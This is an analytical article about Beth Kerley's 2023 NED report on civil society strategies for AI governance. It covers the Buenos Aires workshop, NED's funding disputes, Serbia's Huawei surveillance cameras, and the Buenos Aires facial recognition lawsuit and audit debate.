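# Beth Kerley's Report "Setting Democratic Ground Rules for AI: Civil Society Strategies"

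## How the report was made and received

*Setting Democratic Ground Rules for AI*, by Beth Kerley (2023), is a 28-page report on how civil society (groups outside government and business) can influence the rules for artificial intelligence (AI). Kerley argues that people and institutions decide what AI systems do by how they design, buy and use them, so democratic institutions and civil society must be able to challenge those choices.

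The International Forum for Democratic Studies published the report in October 2023. The Forum is the research arm of the National Endowment for Democracy (NED), a private foundation in Washington that gives grants to non-governmental groups abroad, mostly with money from the US government. Kerley runs the Forum's work on emerging technologies. She has a doctorate in history from Harvard and is a former associate editor of the *Journal of Democracy*.

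Kerley uses "AI" broadly, to include chatbots, facial recognition, predictive policing software and programs that assess applications for welfare benefits. AI governance means the laws, norms, institutions and company practices that determine how people build and use such systems. A civil society organisation (CSO) is any non-governmental, non-commercial group, such as a rights organisation, a watchdog or a union. Most of the report's contributors come from digital rights groups, which defend privacy, free expression and other rights where technology affects them, or from open government groups, which press for public access to official data, contracts and decisions. The two kinds of group are natural allies, but their aims occasionally conflict. For example, Kerley mentions Brazilian officials who invoked data protection law to avoid releasing public information.

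Kerley describes four kinds of work for civil society organizations (CSOs): raising awareness, strategic litigation, engaging governments on laws and policies, and promoting responsible ways of developing AI. Strategic litigation means bringing a lawsuit to change law or policy as well as to settle a dispute. Much of the advice on governments concerns public procurement, the process and rules for buying goods and services, because governments can set conditions that AI sellers must meet. The report also refers repeatedly to algorithmic impact assessments (AIAs), which are structured reviews of the harm an automated system could do, ideally done before anyone uses the system and repeated afterwards. Several contributors wanted binding regulation and thought "soft law", meaning guidelines and voluntary commitments that no court can enforce, was too weak. The report uses "global majority" to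 mean the countries of Africa, Asia, Latin America and the Middle East, where most people live.

### The Buenos Aires workshop

The report's material comes from a private workshop that the Argentine fact-checking organisation Chequeado hosted in Buenos Aires on 11 and 12 May 2023. Roughly forty people attended, most of them based in Latin America. They were mainly practitioners from digital rights and open data groups, along with academic researchers and a few people from companies. They discussed what different professions fail to understand about AI, its effects on privacy, problems of bias and explainability, and whether civil society could use AI tools itself.

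Kerley then compiled the discussion into the report. Her name appears on the cover as an author's would, but she is listed as the editor in the back pages. In the acknowledgments, she credits the participants with the ideas and describes the framing as an editorial choice. She also warns that the points do not necessarily reflect a consensus in the group and are not official positions of the Forum or NED.

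That warning should be taken literally. Kerley attributes many points to "one participant", "some" or "several", and gives no vote, headcount or list of those present. When several participants call binding regulation critical, readers can't tell whether that means three people or fifteen, or how many others disagreed or kept quiet. Kerley also doesn't explain how the Forum chose whom to invite.

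Kerley offers the endnotes as further reading and cautions that they are not necessarily what contributors had in mind when they spoke. Three of the 39 notes cite items from June, August and September 2023, after the workshop had ended, so contributors could not have been referring to them. A reader who follows a note to check a participant's claim may find a related article instead of the evidence for it.

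A document like this is good evidence of what experienced campaigners worry about, what obstacles they have faced and which tactics they have tried. Some of the groups, for example, had become reluctant to help companies assess new systems, because developers had used their involvement to gain legitimacy and then ignored their recommendations. Even a small number of first-hand accounts is enough to establish that this problem exists.

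The report is poor evidence of how often any strategy works. Kerley points to litigation over facial recognition in Buenos Aires as a model, but a CSO with a small budget can't judge its own odds from a single case. It would need to know about the suits that failed and the ones that groups dropped for lack of money, and have some idea of what would have happened without a suit. Few company representatives attended the workshop, and Kerley does not mention any government officials there, so the complaints about uninterested firms and unprepared ministries come largely from one side. The workshop took place only two months after OpenAI released GPT-4, and Kerley acknowledges that the effects of generative AI on public information fell mostly outside the discussion.

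### The people behind it

The report quotes eight contributors by name, in short passages set apart from the main text. Three work in Argentina: Eduardo Bertoni of the Inter-American Institute of Human Rights, Natalia Carfi of the Open Data Charter, and Eduardo Ferreyra of the Asociación por los Derechos Civiles, a civil rights association. Carolina Botero of Fundación Karisma in Colombia and Bruno Bioni of Data Privacy in Brazil are also from Latin America. The other three are Krzysztof Izdebski of the Stefan Batory Foundation in Poland, Vidushi Marda of REAL ML in India, and Renee Sieber of McGill University in Canada.

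Izdebski rejects the phrase "responsible AI", arguing that responsibility belongs to the people and institutions that create and deploy a program. This is close to Kerley's own thesis. Bioni wants universities and civil society to carry out civic audits so that companies and governments are not the only enforcers. Botero is more pessimistic. She thinks the state, academia and civil society lag too far behind to rethink the direction of AI development, and are left "condemned to deal with the consequences".

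Several of the eight already had ties to the Forum. NED's web page for Kerley's report lists three earlier Forum studies: one on AI surveillance (2022), which Ferreyra co-wrote, one on smart cities (2022), which Kerley co-wrote, and one on the digitalisation of government (2023), to which Izdebski contributed. Marda had been a guest on the Forum's podcast. Eleven of the report's 39 endnotes refer to those three studies, which also supply some of its most concrete examples, including the Huawei cameras in Belgrade and the dealings between surveillance vendors and officials in Mauritius. It is not improper for a research group to build on its own work, but agreement between the 2023 report and the earlier studies is not independent confirmation, since many of the same people worked on both.

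### NED as publisher and funder

The report says some participants felt that even within civil society the range of debate was "limited by the preferred narratives of tech policy funders". That concern could apply to NED itself, a large funder of civil society that made more than 1,700 grants a year in over 90 countries at the time of the report. The Global Democracy Coalition's *When Aid Fades* (2025) puts NED's grants to civil society at $286 million a year. It also reports that nearly half of the organisations it surveyed worldwide got 50% or more of their budgets from US sources. Such groups have reason to notice which views American funders prefer.

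To the Forum's credit, Kerley printed the criticism, but she did not apply it to NED. The report may slightly reflect a funder's preferences. Part of its urgency comes from the spread of authoritarian models of AI, and Kerley names companies based in China as the most prominent makers of systems likely to put data in authoritarian hands. Her named examples of state surveillance come from Serbia, Argentina and Mauritius, and none come from the United States. That could simply be because NED works abroad, as did most of the participants. Kerley also writes that AI's privacy risks extend beyond Chinese products, and much of the report concerns private companies and elected governments.

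The closest thing to evidence that any participant in the Buenos Aires workshop received NED money is a comment by Christopher Walker, NED's vice-president for studies until 2025. In the National Endowment for Democracy's *Saying "Farewell" to NED Vice-President Christopher Walker*, he recalled that the Forum had drawn on "NED grantees, future grantees, and other experts" for its work on the global reach of authoritarian states. He was not discussing the workshop, and his comment does not establish that any of the eight named contributors received a grant.

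NED relies on a yearly appropriation from Congress and by law cannot keep significant cash reserves, as the National Endowment for Democracy (2025) told a federal court when it sued the Trump administration on 5 March 2025. The administration was withholding $167 million that the State Department had already committed to NED, and the department had refused to commit about $72 million more. NED officials said the freeze had forced them to furlough 75% of their staff, according to WBHM's *Democracy-promoting organization sues the Trump administration over withheld funds*. The Forum had suspended its activities on 1 March, which its staff blamed on "the inability to access Congressionally appropriated funds" in a notice to readers on the National Endowment for Democracy's site.

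By early June 2025 the government had released roughly $220 million of NED's $315 million for the year, according to the court's opinion, which FindLaw publishes. On 11 August Judge Dabney Friedrich ordered it to stop withholding the rest. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *National Endowment for Democracy v. United States of America*, the judge reasoned that the administration could not refuse to pay merely because NED's projects did not match its priorities. NED went back to court in March 2026 over about $105 million of the following year's money, but withdrew its request for an emergency order within weeks. The government has asked the court to dismiss the case, and at the end of October 2026 the docket showed no ruling.

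Congress has supported NED's funding more than the White House has. The administration requested no money for NED in fiscal 2026, but in January 2026 the House voted 291 to 127 against removing its funding, according to International Business Times UK's *Full list 81 House Republicans who voted against defunding 315m democracy fund*. A similar attempt failed in the Senate, as Igoe (2026) reported in *Conservative push to defund US democracy org falls flat*, and NED received a full-year appropriation of $315 million in February. The administration again requested nothing for fiscal 2027, according to Legis1. The House passed its State Department spending bill in July, according to Roll Call's *Fiscal 2027 State Department spending bill passed by House* (2026), and the text published by the U.S. Congress provides $296.1 million for NED. No full-year law has followed. A stopgap measure funds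 the government at 2026 levels until 11 December 2026, according to the National Association of Counties' *Senate Appropriations Committee releases all twelve appropriations bills* (2026).

Some of the doubts come from people who know the organisation. Owen Kirby used to work for the International Republican Institute, one of four "core institutes" that NED funds. In *Whither the National Endowment for Democracy?* (2026), Kirby argues that a growing share of NED's appropriation pays for offices and executive salaries in Washington, and that Congress renews it out of habit. Kirby gives no figure for that share. NED says in *NED's Sharpened Execution* that at least 83 cents of every dollar go directly to its partners. The two claims may not conflict, because Kirby also counts the institutes' costs.

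The Forum is working again. The National Endowment for Democracy's *About the International Forum for Democratic Studies* lists seven staff, including Kerley, now a senior program officer and still in charge of research on technology. The participants' worry about funders now looks too narrow. They feared that funders would shape what civil society talks about, but two years after the 2023 report, an administration with other priorities nearly silenced the organisation that had recorded their concern.

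### Launch and circulation

The Forum presented the report online on 24 October 2023. Kerley summarised the findings, Carfi and Eduardo Carrillo commented, and Ryan Heath moderated, according to the National Endowment for Democracy's *Setting Democratic Ground Rules for AI* (2023). Heath was then the global technology correspondent of the news site Axios. Carfi is one of the report's eight named contributors. Carrillo co-directs TEDIC, a Paraguayan digital rights group, and co-wrote a study of border surveillance in Brazil and Paraguay that Kerley cites. The Forum also issued a Spanish edition, a sensible step because most of the contributors worked in Latin America.

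An adapted version of the report led the November issue of the Forum's newsletter, *Digital Directions* (2023), and Kerley condensed the report for the online magazine Persuasion, in *AI: Democracy's Ally or Enemy?*. The essay keeps the main thesis and several of the examples but explains less about how the material came about. Kerley describes a conference with experts from a number of countries but leaves out the warning that they had reached no consensus. Her later essay on AI tools for civil society, in the National Endowment for Democracy's *AI for Civil Society* (2024), cites the report.

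Other organisations shared the report without assessing it. The longest piece is The Communication Initiative's *Setting Democratic Ground Rules for AI*, a summary for people who work in development and social change. It follows the Forum's list of eight highlights and adds examples from the main text. According to its source line, the Forum sent the release on 25 October, the day after the launch. The Global Democracy Coalition's *Setting democratic ground rules for AI* is a catalogue entry that repeats the Forum's blurb.

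All of this circulation came from the author, her employer and sympathetic organisations. It shows that the report reached at least some of its intended readers, but not that anyone outside this circle tested its recommendations. A general web search for the title returns no independent reviews or scholarly citations. The search may have missed citations, since many appear only in scholarly databases, but it would be less likely to miss a prominent critique.

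## Finding out what an AI system does and whom it harms

A group that wants to challenge an AI system must first learn what the system is, which Kerley treats as harder than it sounds. Her material suggests an order of inquiry, though she gives no checklist. The group should establish what kind of system it faces, then who chose, built and sold it, what data and goals shaped it, whom it affects, and which facts somebody is withholding.

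People can learn little about what a system does from the label "AI" alone. One experienced practitioner at the workshop sorted the useful applications into three kinds: tools that organise masses of information, tools that detect threats or anomalies (such as a deepfake or an odd government contract) and tools that make predictions. A group needs different evidence to check each kind. It can check a document-sorting tool by looking for what the tool missed. A prediction that a claimant will commit fraud is harder to check, because the office may cut off the payments before anyone finds out whether the prediction was right.

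Kerley wrote in 2023 that many of the AI systems then affecting democracy were very different from GPT-4, though experts expected large general-purpose models to become the base for more specialised products. Mistakes in such products are harder to trace because they may come from the base model, the company that adapted it or the office that used it.

### Why Kerley does not treat AI as an agent

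Kerley objects to language that hides the people who should answer for an AI system's decisions. A claimant who is told only that "the algorithm refused the claim" has nobody to question, even though an official bought the program, a developer decided what it should optimise, and a manager decided whether staff could overrule it. Democratic accountability works through courts, journalists and legislators demanding reasons from each of these people. Kerley adds that an agency violates principles of due process found in many democratic constitutions if it cannot explain a decision it made with the help of AI.

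Izdebski objects to the term "responsible AI" for this reason. A program cannot testify, pay compensation or resign. The term also lets a vendor present responsibility as a feature of the product, when much depends on how the buyer uses that product. Some participants raised the same objection to "accountable AI", and even to "AI" itself.

The dispute is partly about wording. Most people who say "responsible AI" presumably mean responsible conduct by the people who make it, and Kerley herself recommends "responsible approaches" to development. Systems that carry out long tasks on their own pose a harder problem, because they may take actions that nobody chose. Shevin, Born and Kirby (2026), in *AI and Democracy*, a study commissioned by the Packard Foundation, write that such systems make questions of delegated decision-making and oversight more urgent. Kerley's argument still holds, since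 somebody chose to delegate the task and set the limits. But it only identifies who should answer for the system, and a watchdog still has to study the system's behaviour to learn what it is likely to do.

Some of the choices that shape an AI system were made long before anyone designed it. If police patrolled one district more heavily than another, their records will show more crime there, and a model trained on those records will learn the pattern. The system's goal also matters. A welfare office that asks for as many fraud cases as possible will get a different program from an office that asks for few false accusations. Kerley notes that exported systems often perform unreliably where institutions or digital records differ, and one Latin American participant warned colleagues to "beware of datasets designed in the global north".

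### Belgrade's cameras

Kerley's main example of tracing a system back to the people behind it comes from Serbia. In early 2019 the interior minister and the police director announced that Belgrade would get 1,000 cameras from the Chinese company Huawei, as part of a system that could recognise faces and number plates. They did not disclose the price, the technical scope or the safeguards. The SHARE Foundation, a Serbian digital rights group, filed freedom of information requests. The authorities refused many of them, the group's director writes in *Starting the Debate on Facial Recognition* (Krivokapić, 2022). The foundation says the Interior Ministry replied that all the procurement documents were "Confidential".

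SHARE then learned that Serbia and China had reached an undisclosed agreement on economic and technical cooperation in 2009, and that agreements with Huawei had followed in 2014 and 2017. A case study on Huawei's own website gave technical details of the project, including upgrades to the ministry's command and data centre, and included a timeline of the company's dealings with the ministry. The page disappeared the day after SHARE publicised it, but an archived copy survives.

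These findings showed that the camera purchase, supposedly made to fight crime, was part of ten years of dealings between two governments and a supplier. They gave journalists and legislators specific agreements to ask about, but they do not prove that Serbia bought the cameras for diplomatic or commercial reasons.

SHARE also asked the public to find the cameras. Its campaign, #hiljadekamera ("thousands of cameras"), produced a map of verified locations that, according to Krivokapić, differed starkly from the modest list the police had issued. Campaigners put stickers with QR codes on camera poles and staged art installations, and a fundraising appeal passed its first goal in less than a week. Statewatch's *Serbia* records that SHARE and two other groups reviewed the ministry's data protection assessment and concluded that it did not meet the legal requirements.

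In 2021 SHARE discovered that a little-noticed consultation was about to close on a draft police law that would have legalised mass biometric surveillance, which means automatically recognising people by their faces or other bodily features. It alerted members of the European Parliament and international rights groups, and the government withdrew the draft within two days. The government withdrew a second draft on 26 December 2022, according to the SHARE Foundation's *Round two of the battle against mass biometric surveillance*. The account of 2021 comes from the campaign's own leader, but the speed of the withdrawal makes it plausible that the pressure mattered. The National Convention on the European Union's *Joint Comments on the Draft Law on Internal Affairs* (2026), from a coalition of Serbian civil society groups, also attributes both withdrawals to public pressure.

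The ministry published a third draft in April 2026. The consultation covered just under 300 articles in 14 working days, while two other police bills were open for comment. The Belgrade Centre for Security Policy, one of the groups that had reviewed the cameras, commented on the accompanying bill on police data in *Коментар на Нацрт закона о обради података о личности* (2026). It welcomed the removal of the most disputed provisions on biometric surveillance but objected that the bill set minimum periods for keeping some data where data protection law calls for maximums.

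Secrecy over purchases remains a problem. Transparency Serbia, an anti-corruption group, proposed that the ministry report its confidential procurements to a parliamentary committee every year. The National Convention on the European Union, a coalition, reports that the ministry refused, saying the committee could always ask for more information. The coalition replied that a committee controlled by the ruling parties was unlikely to ask. In May the ministry published its report on the consultation without a revised bill.

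The cameras remained after the disputed provisions were dropped. CEPA's *A Disturbing Marriage* reports that Belgrade has several thousand and that the authorities have admitted the cameras can support facial recognition. In SEE Check's *Facial Recognition Technology Brings Negative Impacts on Civil Liberties and Human Rights*, Krivokapić, citing information from the police, said that the cameras did only "traditional" surveillance and that the police had acquired no recognition software. But that interview took place when there were just over a thousand cameras, so it doesn't show whether the police use facial recognition now.

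If the police do use it, their legal basis is weak. Pisarić (2026), in *Personal Data Processing by the Police in Serbia*, argues that under the case law of the European Court of Human Rights, general provisions are too unclear a basis for video surveillance that lets police process biometric data. Mijatovic, in *Serbia's draft Personal Data Protection Law*, reports that the Ministry of Justice published a new draft data protection law on 30 July 2026 with rules on AI, video surveillance and biometric identification. The draft would require an impact assessment and the data protection commissioner's opinion for high-risk AI systems.

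SHARE's campaign exposed a secret deal and helped deny the police an explicit legal basis for mass biometric surveillance, but it did not stop the cameras from spreading. Cameras are also only one means of surveillance. EDRi's *14 students and opposition politicians targeted by spyware in Serbia* (2026) reports SHARE's finding that at least 14 people in Serbia, including student activists and opposition politicians, were targeted with advanced spyware in 2026.

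### How the harms arise

Data protection law has traditionally focused on identifying information such as names and identity numbers. Kerley argues that AI weakens this approach because a system can combine other kinds of data to work out who someone is. For example, a location record without a name may show where a phone is at night and where it is on weekdays, and few people share both addresses. A system can also infer that someone belongs to a demographic group and treat them differently without learning their name. Consent offers limited protection because a company can draw such inferences from patterns in data that other people agreed to share.

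Kerley also warned in 2023 that language models could deduce an author's personal attributes from subtle cues in text, which threatens dissidents who write anonymously. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (2026), Lermen, Paleka and colleagues went further and identified people from their pseudonymous posts. They used language models to extract identifying details, search for candidate matches and compare the most promising. In their best result, the method found 68% of the true matches, with 90% of its proposed matches correct. The best older method found almost none. The models relied on what people wrote about as well as how they wrote, so disguising one's style would not be enough to stay anonymous.

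Other harms come from errors. A model learns the common patterns in its training data, so it tends to do worse for people whose circumstances are unusual. Kerley's examples include benefit claimants who lack digital ID or are falsely flagged as fraud risks, and members of marginalised groups whom facial recognition misidentifies. Such errors can go unnoticed because a system that repeatedly fails the same small group may still perform well on average.

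Workplace software often harms workers because of what it does not record. One participant described a management program that penalised a delivery worker for stopping because of an accident. A program that tracks only movement and delivery times cannot distinguish an accident from idleness, and a worker with no human manager to appeal to has no way to explain what happened. Kerley also counts among those harmed the people, often in global majority countries, who label training data and moderate content for low pay and sometimes suffer psychological harm.

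### When democratic values conflict

Privacy advocates want organisations to collect as little data as possible, but testing for discrimination may require them to collect more, including sensitive facts such as ethnicity. Kerley notes this conflict but doesn't work through an example. Invented figures can illustrate how serious it can be.

Suppose a benefits system checks 10,000 claimants for fraud. It flags 4% of a majority group of 9,000, which is 360 people, and 14% of a minority group of 1,000, which is 140 people. In total, it flags 500 people, or 5% of all claimants. An auditor without group data sees only this overall rate, which would be the same if the system had flagged 5% of each group. With group data, the auditor can see that minority claimants are three and a half times as likely to be flagged as majority claimants, and that they make up 10% of claimants but 28% of those flagged.

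The gap would not prove discrimination, because the auditor would still need to know how many honest people in each group the system had flagged. That requires reliable investigation results as well as group data. One compromise is to collect group data from only a sample of claimants and keep it from the staff who decide cases. But a random sample of 200 claimants would include about 20 people from the minority, and the system would flag about three of them, too few to support a firm conclusion. Protecting privacy this way therefore makes discrimination harder to detect, especially against small groups.

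People with similar aims disagree over open and closed AI models. A closed model stays under its developer's control, while anyone can download and adapt an open one. Kerley worries that closed models leave power and information with a few large companies. But open models are easier to use for anti-democratic ends, and smaller developers may have less money to spend on reducing harm. In her essay in Persuasion, she also raises the risks of deepfakes that mislead voters and harassment meant to silence opponents.

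Whether a model should be open depends largely on how dangerous it is and whether outside scrutiny would make it safer. A developer can withdraw a closed model but cannot recall copies of an open one. Outsiders can test an open model without asking permission, though they may still know nothing about its training data. Openness also doesn't spread power very widely, because running large models takes computing capacity. Shevin and colleagues report that six to eight firms dominate access to chips, computing power, data and infrastructure. Kerley considers the disagreements about openness valid and takes no side.

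### What gets in the way

Secrecy is the most obvious obstacle, and it is not limited to authoritarian states. *Researchers Detail How AI Systems Can Enable Authoritarianism* (Bernard, 2026) describes a study by Sania, Ziosi and Barez of six systems, including British facial recognition vans, an Amsterdam program for detecting welfare fraud and a policing platform in Xinjiang. The researchers found more technical detail about the Xinjiang platform than about the number plate readers of Flock, a private American company. Information was scarcest on design, development and testing, when many of the important choices are made. The researchers studied only systems with enough reliable public information, so the typical system may be even more obscure.

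Companies often use intellectual property claims to justify withholding information, even when their product performs a sensitive public function. Chains of resellers can also hide who supplied a product. Some opacity is technical, since even developers may struggle to explain why a complex model reached a particular result. But Kerley warns that too much talk of "black boxes" can distract from things people can examine, such as contracts, consultations and effects. SHARE, for example, learned a good deal about Belgrade's cameras without seeing any source code.

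Even a well-documented system can do harm that is hard to demonstrate. If people avoid a protest because cameras cover the square, there may be no victim to bring a complaint and no record that the cameras deterred anyone. Ferreyra advises showing concrete cases in which a system changed people's behaviour or lives.

People can also misunderstand each other when they use the same terms. Kerley reports that the public takes "explainable AI" to mean that someone can describe the system in plain language, while computer scientists mean that they can decipher the algorithm. In technical circles, "trustworthy" often refers to speed and accuracy, but a rights group would expect it to include fairness. A company could meet its own definitions of both terms and still leave a claimant without an understandable reason for a refusal.

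### Present harms and existential risk

Participants also blamed popular commentary, which they thought presented AI as either a cure for social problems or an imminent catastrophe. They criticised the media for relying on a handful of AI "godfathers", and complained that talk of existential risk (the possibility of AI causing human extinction or a permanent loss of human control) draws attention away from people whom AI is already harming.

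The best direct test does not support this, at least for public opinion. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), Hoes and Gilardi showed news headlines about AI to a total of 10,800 people in three survey experiments. Headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms, which already concerned them more. The experiments did not measure newspaper space, legislators' time or grant money, all of which are limited, so the participants could still be right about those. In a counterexample from Kerley's own report, activists in Argentina used the publicity around the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in AI development to start conversations with technology researchers.

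That letter, which the Future of Life Institute published, makes its own democratic argument. It lists decisions such as whether to automate away jobs, risk losing control of civilisation or let machines flood society's information channels with propaganda, and states that "such decisions must not be delegated to unelected tech leaders." The institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* (2025) calls for a ban on developing AI that would outperform humans at essentially all cognitive tasks, to be lifted only with broad scientific consensus on safety and "strong public buy-in". On this view, a catastrophic risk is a particularly clear case for public control because a few companies would be imposing it on everyone.

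People who accept that principle can still disagree about how likely catastrophe is and what to do about it. Licensing powerful models, for example, might reduce the danger but also entrench the few companies able to comply. Kerley's report is less dismissive than some of the comments it records. It recognises near-, mid- and long-term risks, but it describes runaway superintelligence as "distant", which already looks dated.

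Shevin and colleagues tried to find common ground in 2025 by interviewing 40 people, from critics of automated welfare systems to Ajeya Cotra of Coefficient Giving, a large funder of work on catastrophic AI risk. They advise funders who worry about nearer-term risks and those who worry about longer-term ones to coordinate around shared goals and solutions instead of arguing over which harms matter most. The interviewees broadly agreed on strong privacy protection, transparency from data centres to deployment, and meaningful ways to appeal decisions. They disagreed about measures such as new liability rules and "kill switches". The agreement is limited because Shevin and colleagues interviewed only a few people aligned with the Trump administration and no venture capitalists or "accelerationists", who want AI development to go faster.

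## Making governments and companies disclose and answer for AI

SHARE learned about Belgrade's cameras partly from a case study on Huawei's website. Few groups can count on such luck, so Kerley lists tools that oblige officials and companies to release information or defend their decisions. Which tool a group uses depends mainly on timing. If it hears of a project before officials sign the contract, it can still try to change the terms. Once the system is running, the group needs records and tests, and if the system has already harmed people, it may have to go to court.

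### Before anyone uses the system

Procurement is the earliest point at which governments can set conditions on AI. They can refuse to buy a system unless the vendor accepts audits, opens its code and makes the product work with other platforms, so that the agency can change supplier later. Kerley adds that governments could penalise companies whose products support digital authoritarianism abroad. Such conditions are better suited to buyers with bargaining power. They can also be easier to campaign for than abstract rights, since some participants found that the public responded especially well to stories about corruption risks and high costs.

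Procurement conditions have no effect when an agency gets a product without buying it. A vendor can offer the police a free trial, for example, which lets them use the product without a tender. Some agencies also let companies draft the request for proposals, so a company can write the requirements to fit its own product.

An AIA is most useful while officials can still redesign or drop the project. Kerley wants later rounds to check the system's outputs as well as its inputs, and the results to reach the people who make decisions. But agencies sometimes outsource the design of AIAs to companies despite the conflict of interest, and officials may lack the training to follow the rules. Where data protection assessments are not public by default, a developer can also identify a risk and file the document without addressing it.

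Test environments, or "sandboxes", let developers try a system on limited data and abandon it if they can't protect privacy. They make sense when the main doubt is technical and the people involved can leave. Kerley warns that developers have tested systems in places such as refugee camps, where people have no real opportunity to refuse. Consent is hardly voluntary if people believe they must sign a form to get food or shelter.

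### Once the system is running

An information request is usually the easiest first step because the group doesn't have to prove that anyone was harmed. The Asociación por los Derechos Civiles (ADC), Ferreyra's organisation, sent one to the Buenos Aires city government the day after the city announced a facial recognition system (ADC, *#ConMiCaraNo*, 2019).

Officials can answer requests only in part or claim an exemption. For Amnesty International's *Sensing the Surveillance State* (August 2026), researchers sent four requests to Argentine authorities and got mostly partial replies. The national security ministry withheld some details of its facial recognition on national security grounds and refused to answer questions about monitoring social media, citing the confidentiality of intelligence work. Kerley points to the same weakness in privacy laws, where security exemptions can leave predictive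 policing and biometric surveillance almost untouched.

Third-party audits are the better choice when a group doubts official claims about how well a system works, but they depend on the auditor having access to the system and measuring the right things. Public registers of algorithmic harms take longer to become useful. They let a lawyer or journalist see that a supposedly isolated mistake has happened elsewhere, but they omit harms to people who never learn that an algorithm was involved.

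A lawsuit can do more than any of these, because a judge can order officials to hand over records and stop using the system. It doesn't require a special AI law, since existing privacy and due process rules may be enough. It is a good choice when officials appear to have exceeded a specific legal limit and the plaintiffs can sustain the case for years. The Buenos Aires case, which Kerley mentions only in a parenthesis, is the best available test of this strategy.

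### The Buenos Aires lawsuit

Buenos Aires launched its Fugitive Facial Recognition System on 25 April 2019. The software took identity numbers from CONARC, the national register of people with outstanding warrants, and fetched their biometric data from RENAPER, the national identity registry. It then compared the data with faces captured by the city's cameras and alerted the police to matches. Abel (2026) writes in *Controles al reconocimiento facial* that this process ran automatically, with no monitoring. A local company, Danaide, installed the system with technology reportedly from NtechLab, according to Biometric Update's *Buenos Aires's facial recognition system to be examined by court*.

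The Observatorio de Derecho Informático Argentino (ODIA), a group that works on law and technology, asked the city for details and received a partial answer. It sued for the rest and won in the first instance. In 2020 it brought a second case, an *amparo* (a fast-track action to protect constitutional rights). ODIA argued that the city had never assessed the system's effect on privacy and had launched it only 22 days after publishing the tender documents. These claims appear in the trial court's ruling, *Observatorio de Derecho Informático Argentino O.D.I.A. y otros contra GCBA sobre amparo* (Juzgado de 1ra Instancia en lo Contencioso Administrativo y Tributario Nº 4, 2022).

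Two residents joined as plaintiffs, as did the Centro de Estudios Legales y Sociales (CELS), a human rights organisation with long experience of cases about policing and espionage. Others submitted opinions as friends of the court, including the digital rights groups Access Now, Derechos Digitales and Fundación Vía Libre, the state workers' union ATE, and CORREPI, which campaigns against police repression.

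At first the argument was about errors. The city reported that the system had produced 3,059 alerts by 15 August 2019, and that police had brought 1,648 people before the courts by 30 October. ODIA divided the second number by the first to estimate the system's effectiveness at 54%. This overstates its effectiveness, because the arrests were counted over a longer period than the alerts. CELS cited an official note that recorded 141 "false positives", people whom police had detained although no court wanted them.

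According to the appeal ruling, Cámara de Apelaciones en lo CATyRC, Sala I's *Observatorio de Derecho Informático Argentino O.D.I.A. y otros contra GCBA sobre amparo* (2023), the city blamed the false positives on courts and register staff who had entered wrong information. It said there had been none since it adjusted the system in September 2019.

The judge, Roberto Gallardo, obtained stronger evidence through his orders. He had the police monitoring centre inspected, asked for CONARC's list, and then asked RENAPER whose biometric data it had sent to the city. RENAPER answered that the city police had made almost 10 million queries about 7.5 million people, according to CELS's *The Court of Appeals of the City of Buenos Aires confirmed the unconstitutionality…* The fugitive register had held about 46,000 records at its largest.

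Tomás Griffa, a CELS lawyer, told Canal Abierto (*Revés judicial para el Gran Hermano porteño*, 2023) that the city had obtained biometric data under an agreement it signed to run the system. The city said the agreement also covered identity checks in criminal investigations, so the queries alone don't prove that the cameras searched for millions of people. A later, more damaging computer analysis found that the search engine contained 15,459 people who were not on the register, as Amnesty International recounts. City law allowed the police to use the system only to find people on the register or named in a court order.

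Gallardo suspended the system on 11 April 2022 and sent the airport security police to seize its data for the experts. The city said the system was not running at the time, so the order mainly prevented a restart. In July the city's highest court removed Gallardo from the case at the city government's request and upheld the government's challenge to the suspension, according to La Nación's *Reconocimiento facial* (2022). Judge Elena Liberatori took over, and in September she ruled that the city had introduced the system unconstitutionally, without properly protecting residents' rights.

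The appeals court upheld her decision on 28 April 2023, two weeks before Kerley's participants met in the same city. It ruled that the city could restart its facial recognition system only once oversight bodies were working properly, someone had investigated whether the system affected people differently depending on their personal characteristics, and the city had told the public how it worked.

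### The argument over how to audit it

After the victory, the parties could not agree on an audit to test the system, so in February 2024 a court kept the suspension in place. It told the city, ODIA, CELS and Vía Libre to work out an institutional framework and a budget, according to Biometric Update's *Buenos Aires' controversial facial recognition network remains in limbo*.

Part of the problem began with the purchase. The city had told the courts that it had bought 300 licences for a service, did not own the software and could not see the source code. Abel reports that when the plaintiffs pressed for details, the vendor said it too had only a commercial licence, for a system another company owned. A tender that required auditable code might have prevented this. Costa's commentary on the appeal ruling, *Sistema de Reconocimiento Facial de Prófugos*, discusses the procurement process and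 the trade secrets, which the ruling left largely unexamined.

Abel describes three depths of audit. The simplest is a "black box" test, which compares the system's inputs with its outputs and can reveal errors and bias without access to the code. It would probably have missed the 15,459 extra people, because software can match faces perfectly against an unlawful list. Finding them requires an audit of the data, including who loaded each name and on what authority. The deepest audit separates the system into modules and tests each one, which is hard without the software owner's help.

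An audit of any depth has to measure what share of alerts are correct, not just what share of faces the system classifies correctly. In a hypothetical example, cameras scan 1,000,000 faces, 20 of which belong to fugitives. The system detects 90% of the fugitives and wrongly matches 0.1% of everyone else. That produces 18 correct alerts and about 1,000 false ones, so under 2% of alerts are correct. The vendor could still truthfully advertise 99.9% accuracy, because the system classified all but about 1,000 of the million faces correctly.

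A stricter setting would make a larger share of alerts correct but miss more fugitives. If it cut false alerts to 100 and correct ones to 12, about 11% of alerts would be correct and the cameras would miss eight fugitives. Buenos Aires's real figures imply a much higher share of correct alerts than either example, but they don't show how many fugitives the cameras missed. The two residents who joined the suit complained that the city had repeatedly claimed effectiveness of 92%, 96% or 100%. Those percentages are not very informative unless the city also explains what it counted.

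The auditor needs a separate false-match rate for each group to answer the appeals court's question about unequal effects. An overall rate can hide a large gap between groups, as it can in fraud checks on benefit claimants.

An auditor also has to trace alerts to the police stop and the court's reply. If the city was right to blame the register for its false positives, police could stop someone who was not wanted even when the software recognised the face correctly.

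### What winning in court changed

The suspension lasted more than four years. Amnesty International still described the system as suspended in its August 2026 report. In October, Abel reported that the courts had lifted the suspension on condition that someone can audit the system, and that the parties were still discussing which type of audit. Abel does not report that the cameras are being used to search for fugitives again.

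The plaintiffs exposed the searches outside the register, kept the system off and made an audit a condition of its return. According to Abel, the latest ruling also stops the vendor from training its own AI on the city's footage. Under the city's new plan, the software would load each profile at a judge's request instead of automatically pulling in the whole register. If the city follows through, this would address the worst abuse the case uncovered.

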